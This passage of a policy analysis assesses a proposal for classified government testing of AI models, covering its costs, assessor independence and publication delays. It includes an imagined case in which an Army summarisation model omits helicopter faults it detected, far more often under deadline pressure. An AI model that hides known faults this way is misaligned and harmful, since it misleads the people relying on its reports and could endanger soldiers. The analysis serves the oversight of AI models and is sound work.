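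The agencies named in the order would write the classified tests. When a developer volunteered a model, the Pentagon would assign it to one of the centres, which would test it on isolated computers and keep full logs. The centre would then report secretly to its sponsor whether the model exceeded each standard, fell short of it or gave an unclear result. The NSA's director would use the report to make the final decision.

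Liu estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards. A staff of 38 to 58 would test 15 to 30 models a year at first. At the later annual cost, that would be roughly $1.3 million to $1.7 million per model, if the low estimates are paired with each other and the high estimates likewise. Congress limits how much work the Pentagon can give to such centres, and 58 people would use about 1% of the current limit.

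The assessors depend on the defence agencies for their money, which could bias them towards their sponsor. Liu argues that they have no stake in the result because AI developers don't pay them, but that only answers the worry about commercial bias. The rules that restrict the assessors' outside work make them more dependent on the Pentagon. The weapons laboratories have the same legal duty of objectivity as the assessors.

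Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but considers them better than an agency that assesses its own work. That seems right, because a director who overruled the centre would leave a written report contradicting the decision, and a congressional committee could ask to see it. But the report would be classified, so the proposal would make the findings more independent but the public no better informed. Publishing how often the director disagreed with the assessors would help, without revealing anything about any model.

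Liu's reasons for passing over the Commerce Department's testing centre are mixed. It lacks the money, but the proposal needs two to five times that centre's whole budget in new money every year, whoever does the tests. The better reason is political, since the order deliberately leaves authority with the security agencies. A civilian sponsor for the assessors might be a workable compromise. (Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models, at a one-time cost of about $2.5 million.)

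### An imagined finding about an Army model

Suppose a team at Livermore studies a language model with public weights that an Army office already uses to summarise helicopter inspection reports. The team writes 2,000 fictional reports, each describing one serious fault, and asks the model for summaries. The model leaves out the fault 2% of the time. When the instructions mention that the helicopter has to fly the next morning, it leaves out the fault 19% of the time. Its internal activity shows that it usually detected the faults it left out.

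In the first case, none of the proposed protections exist. The team's manager asks for another round of tests, which is reasonable and takes six weeks. The laboratory's reviewer sees the Army's name in the draft and sends it to the Army, which wants time to fix the problem. Neither of the department's August orders limits either delay. The team can ask the integrity official for help, but the official can only advise.

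The Army could also have the weakness classified. Executive Order 13526 forbids classifying information to hide an error or prevent embarrassment, but it allows officials to classify vulnerabilities in systems that matter to national security. An official could reasonably argue for classification here, because an enemy who could slip a false deadline into the instructions might keep damaged helicopters flying. The classification would last ten years by default and could last 25.

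An experienced author would avoid much of this by leaving the Army out of the paper. The general result would then probably pass review. Readers would learn that the model hides faults under time pressure, but not that soldiers rely on it.

Now suppose the protections are in place. Before the first test, the team deposits its plan, code and fictional reports in a public archive at a university. On the day it confirms the result, it tells the Army, the civilian co-sponsor and the outside board. The Army gets 90 days to fix the problem, as software security researchers often give manufacturers. The team sends its draft for review within 30 days, and the reviewers have 45 days to mark any secret passages.

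| Who could delay the paper | Without the protections | With them |
|---|---|---|
| The team's manager | No limit while it is a draft | 30 days |
| The laboratory's reviewers | No deadline in the August orders | A further 45 days |
| The Army, while it fixes the model | No limit | 90 days from the first notice, alongside the review |
| An official who classifies the weakness | 10 years by default, up to 25 | The same for the marked passages, while the rest appears on day 90 |

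Livermore's paper should appear after about three months, perhaps without the Army's name. An official might still classify all of it. The board could then say publicly that it objected to a decision, but not what the decision concerned. The official could hardly recall the plan for the experiment, which would already be public. A university team that had never seen the result could use that plan, download the model and run the experiment itself, which might take another three months.

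That route would fail if the Army had retrained the model on its own inspection records, because the university could test only the original. Only people with access to the Army's version could answer the question, and their answer could legally stay secret for up to 25 years.
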